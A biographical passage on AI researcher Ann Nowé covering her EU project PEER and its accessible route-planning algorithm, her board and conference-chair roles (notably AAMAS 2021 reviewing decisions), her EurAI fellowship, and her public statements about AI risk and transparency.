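Nowé was still head of the lab in spring 2026, and there is no sign that she had changed posts by December. She also coordinates the Flemish AI research programme's challenge on embodied AI, which covers systems that act in the physical world, such as robots. The programme takes its research problems from four areas (health, industry, energy, and government and citizens) and aims to get companies and public bodies to use the results.

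Her largest current project outside the lab is probably PEER ("The hyPEr ExpeRt collaborative AI assistant"). The EU project runs from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2027 and has a total budget of €7,737,900, according to INESC TEC's *The Hyper Expert Collaborative AI Assistant*. VUB leads a consortium of 13 partners from nine countries. The original members include the city of Amsterdam, universities in Eindhoven, Prague and Kraków, and companies such as Fujitsu and the Portuguese retailer Sonae, according to openresearch.amsterdam. Some participants have since left.

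PEER deals with sequential decisions, in which a person or program chooses a series of actions, as in planning a route. Its premise is that people distrust AI in such tasks because they don't understand the system and it doesn't capture what they want. The partners therefore involve users from the design stage and build systems that can take feedback while planning. They are also developing an "AI acceptance index", a set of scales for measuring how far users trust and accept a system.

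The Amsterdam part of the project is the closest to Nowé's own research. Most route planners minimise distance or travel time. Somebody in a wheelchair may also care about narrow pavements, poor surfaces and the number of crossings, and people weigh these differently. Computing the full Pareto front of routes before asking questions to find the user's favourite can take a long time. Interviews also showed that people with limited mobility were willing to interact with the planner only a couple of times, and would often just pick a route that was good enough.

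Nowé co-authored *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (Speziali, Röpke et al., 2026), which presents an algorithm for such users. The planner shows a single route, and the user says what to improve. The planner then looks for a new route that is better in that respect, and the user chooses between the two.

To see why this saves time, suppose that the first route is 1,000 metres long with 8 crossings (made-up numbers), and that no shorter route has fewer crossings. The planner can rule out longer routes with more crossings, because they are worse on both counts. The remaining routes are either shorter with more crossings or longer with fewer, so if the user asks for fewer crossings, the planner searches only the longer routes.

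The planner still has to set the size of the change, and it does this with a *referent*, a point that sets a limit on every objective. The new route must be strictly better than the referent on all of them, so a referent with 8 crossings guarantees a route with fewer than 8. In the main experiments, the planner picked the available referent closest to the midpoint between the current route and the best possible route for the chosen objective. If the current route is 1,000 metres long with 8 crossings, and the route with the fewest crossings is 1,600 metres long with 2, the midpoint is 1,300 metres and 5 crossings. Aiming for the middle avoids tiny improvements that would use up the user's patience.

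The planner first calculates the lowest possible total from every point to the destination, separately for each objective. It then searches by extending partial routes through the street network and dropping those that cannot meet the limits. With a limit of 8 crossings, for example, it drops a partial route that already has 5 if at least 3 more lie ahead.

Speziali and colleagues compared their algorithm with an established method that builds a statistical model of the user's preferences and asks the most informative questions. That method needs the whole Pareto front in advance. On two artificial fronts with 30 solutions each, 300 simulated users answered up to 15 queries. The new algorithm found better solutions in the first few queries, which matter most if real users soon stop answering. They also ran a test on a real routing problem in Amsterdam.

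The result is promising, but the experiments simulated users as mathematical functions with some random noise. The comparison also slightly favoured the new algorithm, because its simulated users both indicated which objective to improve and compared two solutions in each round, while those of the older method only compared solutions. A trial with people who need accessible routes would be a much better test. Amsterdam plans to build a prototype with such users and publish its accessibility data.

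PEER's best-known figure so far comes from a different use case, in which employees collecting online orders in a shop can get in customers' way. Reinforcement learning produced picking strategies with up to 50% fewer encounters than strategies that considered only the orders. *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, presents this as a result of the project's first year. But Fábio Neves-Moreira and Pedro Amorim published the underlying paper in 2023, and PEER only started in October of that year, so they must have done much of the work before the project began. Nowé was not an author. Her publications in the project include a 2024 paper on MOMAland, a collection of test problems for multi-objective learning with several agents.

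Two further prototypes, both with VUB among the contributors, came out on 18 May 2026. *Prototype of MVP#2 for Image-Based Quality Control (PDT)* (2026) is an assistant for inspecting products from images at the French company Proditec. *Prototype of MVP#2 for Warehouse Configuration Management (DAT)* (2026) helps to configure warehouses and involves Datacation, a company that was not an original partner. Both are software releases without published test results, and the project has until September 2027 to show how well its assistants work for their intended users.

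## Service to AI associations and public explanation of AI

Much of Nowé's work outside VUB has been for AI associations and conferences. She has also spent a growing part of her time explaining AI to people outside the field.

### Association boards

The first board Nowé joined was that of the Benelux Association for Artificial Intelligence (BNVKI). According to BNVKI, 19 Dutch researchers founded its predecessor in 1981, and a Belgian association followed in Brussels in 1983. VUB credits Luc Steels, who founded the AI Lab that same year, with starting the Belgian association. The two associations merged in 1998, and Luxembourg joined in 2008. BNVKI covers the AI research groups of all the universities in the three countries and organises a yearly conference, BNAIC, according to EurAI's *BNVKI*.

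Nowé sat on the board from 2008 to 2015. According to her curriculum vitae, she chaired the association for the last four years, her second term, so she probably took over in about 2012. Tom Lenaerts later held the same post.

BNVKI represents the region in the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI, formerly ECCAI), whose members are associations, not individual researchers. EurAI promotes AI research, teaching and applications across Europe. Nowé was on its board from 2011 to 2016, and for about four of those years she also led BNVKI.

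The third, more specialised board was that of IFAAMAS, the non-profit foundation behind AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Its 27 directors serve six-year terms, and an election fills nine of the seats every two years (Spaan, 2018, *Results of the IFAAMAS Board Election*). Nowé joined the board in 2018. A full term would have ended in 2024, which fits the VUB AI Lab's description of her as a former member.

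Nowé's longest commitment is to the Adaptive Learning Agents workshops, held every year alongside AAMAS. She joined the senior steering committee in 2003, when learning among several agents was already one of COMO's main subjects, and was still a member in June 2020. She won a best paper award at the workshop in 2015 and, according to VUB, shared another in 2018 with Diederik Roijers, Luisa Zintgraf and Pieter Libin. From 2010 to 2015 she also sat on a technical committee of the engineers' association IEEE covering reinforcement learning and closely related control methods.

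### The EurAI fellowship

EurAI made Nowé a fellow in 2023. The fellowship programme began in 1999 and recognises "significant, sustained contributions" to AI in Europe. At most 3% of the members of EurAI's associations can be fellows, according to the *Second Call for EurAI Fellows 2023* circulated by AEPIA, the Spanish AI association.

Under the Benelux procedure described in BNVKI's *EurAI honors*, at least two senior members from different universities must back a candidate for the EurAI fellowship, and the board can suggest no more than three people to EurAI each year. The fellowship therefore reflects the judgement of other researchers, and being well known in the associations, as Nowé was, presumably helps.

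EurAI (2023) named Nowé one of six fellows that year, praising her "exceptional work" in multi-agent reinforcement learning and multi-objective optimisation and mentioning two of her conference posts. VUB AI Lab's *Prof Ann Nowé a EurAI Fellow in 2023* (2023) also cites her efforts to promote the ethical and responsible adoption and governance of AI as a reason. EurAI's own text, however, describes this as FARI's aim, so her research was probably the main reason for the fellowship.

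### Chairing conferences

Nowé has been both a programme chair, in charge of selecting a conference's papers, and a general chair, responsible for the whole event. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so the people who run them influence what the field reads.

| Event | Place | Nowé's role |
|---|---|---|
| AAMAS 2021 | Online | Programme chair, with Ulle Endriss |
| EWRL 2023 (European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning) | Brussels | General chair |
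| ECAI 2023 (European Conference on Artificial Intelligence) | Kraków | General chair |
| AAMAS 2025 | Detroit | General chair, with Sanmay Das |
| AAMAS 2026 | Paphos | Chair of the Blue Sky Ideas track, with Michael Winikoff |
| HHAI 2026 (Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence) | Brussels | Chair, exact role unclear |

EWRL (2023) was a three-day workshop on VUB's campus in September, with more than 100 posters and a talk by David Silver of Google DeepMind called "Beyond AlphaGo". Two VUB researchers, Willem Röpke and Raphael Avalos, handled local organisation. ECAI, the other 2023 event, covers the whole of AI. Filos-Ratsikas (2023), in *ECAI-23 joint call for papers/Workshops/tutorials*, lists Kobi Gal as the programme chair, so he, not Nowé, was in charge of the papers.

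The HHAI conference is about AI systems that work with people instead of replacing them, which is also the subject of Nowé's PEER project. VUB and ULB hosted the conference's fifth edition from 6 to 10 July 2026, according to BNVKI's *Call for papers hybrid human artificial intelligence HHAI 2026*. The VUB AI Lab calls Nowé a chair without saying which kind. She was one of six editors of the proceedings, which include *Characterising HHAI as a research field* (2026). Another editor, André Meyer-Vitali, was a programme chair, according to CERTAIN (2026), an EU project on trustworthy AI. Nowé may have been a general chair, since the conference was in her own city, but she could have edited the proceedings as either a general or a programme chair.

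VUB's research portal lists Nowé and three colleagues as chairs at the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in July 2025 and July 2026. They probably chaired a session rather than the whole conference.

### What a programme chair decides

Nowé and Endriss first had to set the calendar for AAMAS 2021. In earlier years, authors could revise a paper rejected by AAAI, another large AI conference, and then send it to AAMAS. The pandemic delayed AAAI's decisions until 1 December 2020, which made this impossible. In their answers to authors and reviewers, Endriss and Nowé explain why they decided against two solutions. Moving the deadline by a few days would have helped hardly anyone, because AAAI's early rejections went to papers with two clearly negative reviews, and few authors can fix such a paper that quickly. A second round of submissions would have delayed decisions until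 mid-February, too late for rejected authors to try the next big conference.

The committee that judged the papers had 21 area chairs, 71 senior members and almost 600 regular reviewers, according to IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2021). Reviewers looked through the abstracts and bid on the papers they wanted. Almost 93% of the assignments followed a "yes" bid, and only 23 reviewers received a paper they had not bid for at all.

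Each paper had at least three reviews. The authors had 72 hours to respond, the reviewers discussed the paper, and a senior member wrote a summary with a recommendation. Nowé and Endriss expected not to change clear decisions. They kept the final decision on borderline papers, because each senior member saw fewer than 2% of the submissions and could not compare a borderline paper with the others among the remaining submissions.

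Of 628 submissions, 612 went to review. The committee accepted 152 as full papers (25%) and another 94 as two-page extended abstracts, for an overall acceptance rate of 40%. Learning, Nowé's own area, received the most submissions (171) and had a full-paper rate of 23%. The rates for the ten areas ranged from 17% to 31%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The chairs also wrote the rules for reviewing. Reviewers had previously given a paper a separate score for each criterion, such as originality or soundness. Endriss and Nowé dropped these scores, partly because they tempt people to calculate a weighted average. With equal weights, a hypothetical mathematical paper that gets 10 for originality, 10 for clarity and 0 for soundness because its main proof is wrong would average 6.7 and beat a correct paper that gets 6 for everything. In multi-objective reinforcement learning,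 which Nowé researches, using weighted totals can miss balanced policies in much the same way.

The rule on posting papers online was more of a compromise. AAMAS reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, but many researchers post their papers early to share results or to prove they had an idea first. The chairs asked authors not to post new versions on public servers during the review period or in the four weeks before the abstract deadline. They admitted that the problem needed more attention from future chairs.

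The job has grown since then. IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2025) reports that the committee accepted 250 of the 1,021 papers reviewed for the Detroit conference as full papers. IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026) reports 1,359 reviewed papers for the following year. In 2026 Nowé and Winikoff chaired the track for visionary ideas, long-term challenges and controversial debate. It accepted 17 of 129 papers, a lower rate than the main conference's. In 2021 the same track had attracted only 43 papers.

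### The COVID-19 initiative

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Nowé led a group that analysed epidemiological data for CLAIRE, a European confederation of AI laboratories. Epidemiological data are records of how a disease spreads, such as counts of infections and hospital admissions over time. She was one of the team leaders interviewed for AIhub's *CLAIRE COVID-19 Initiative Video Series*, and discussed her reasons for joining, her team's work and its dealings with policymakers.

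Her work with Libin on epidemics made her an obvious person to ask. It is unclear how much the CLAIRE group's analyses affected any government's decisions.

### Public statements on AI

Nowé has explained reinforcement learning to other researchers, for example in tutorials at AAMAS in 2012, 2014 and 2016. In March 2018, she contributed with Youri Coppens and Denis Steckelmacher to an early media piece for a wider audience, "Kan je een computer leren fietsen?" ("Can you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?").

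Her best-known, or at least most direct, remark about the dangers of AI comes from an interview with Linda A. Thompson for a VUB anniversary magazine. The interview is undated but almost certainly from 2019, because Thompson writes that Nowé has headed the lab "since last year", and FRIS lists her start date as October 2018. Thompson also writes that the AI Experience Centre, which opened in 2019, is still in preparation.

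In it, Nowé says that one of the lab's missions is to give people a more realistic picture of AI. She calls it a big misconception that "robots with a will of their own" will turn on humans, and adds, "I don't think that is ever going to happen." As an example of the technology, she gives an exoskeleton for factory workers, which carries the weight while the person does the fine work.

This is a strong prediction about a narrow scenario. An AI system can do harm without hostility or a will of its own, simply because it has learned the wrong thing, a problem Nowé has worked on since her doctorate. A reinforcement learning agent, for example, can damage a machine while exploring.

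In the interview, she also called for more transparent AI. Many AI systems are "black boxes", whose users can see the inputs and outputs but not the reason for a decision. Alongside these, Nowé wanted "white box" algorithms that could explain their reasoning, partly so that people could learn from the machine.

In the abstract of a talk on trustworthy reinforcement learning, published in Örebro University's *AASS Seminar* (2023), Nowé wrote that the growing power of deep reinforcement learning had made its methods more complex, and that the traditional convergence guarantees no longer held. The learned policies had also become more complicated, yet researchers had done much less to explain them than other kinds of machine learning.

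Later that year the AI Lab turned 40, about a year after ChatGPT came out. AI researchers call periods of plentiful money and enthusiasm "summers", and periods when disappointment reduces both "winters". Nowé told VUB that the field was now in "a real heatwave", and that the lab could use its 40 years of experience to guide governments, businesses and citizens through the hype.

Nowé was one of eight organisers of "Europe's Vision on Responsible AI", a public debate on AI policy held on 28 April 2025. She also moderated a FARI conference session, *Session 2- Do’s and Don’ts for Human, AI, and Robot Collaboration*, about when it is socially useful for people to work with AI systems and robots, and how to divide tasks and responsibilities between them.

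Her fullest recent statement is the undated profile, apparently from 2026, in which she describes her change of thesis topic. Nowé tells VUB that she wants to present AI's true potential on the basis of scientific evidence, "beyond the hype surrounding generative AI". She repeats the heatwave comparison and worries that even young researchers now struggle to see the big picture. She considers it her responsibility to guide them, and she wants to help guide the public too.

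In the profile, Nowé also gives her clearest account of when people should trust an AI system. They need to know whether the algorithm does what its designers believe it does, and whether anyone can explain the strategy it has learned. She adds a point about fairness that she did not make in the 2019 interview. In an energy grid, for example, the participants have different interests and want to keep their autonomy, so a central controller is often not feasible, and the system has to share both the effort and the benefits fairly. She does not discuss hostile robots in the profile, and after seven years of rapid progress in AI, her 2019 prediction may no longer be her view.
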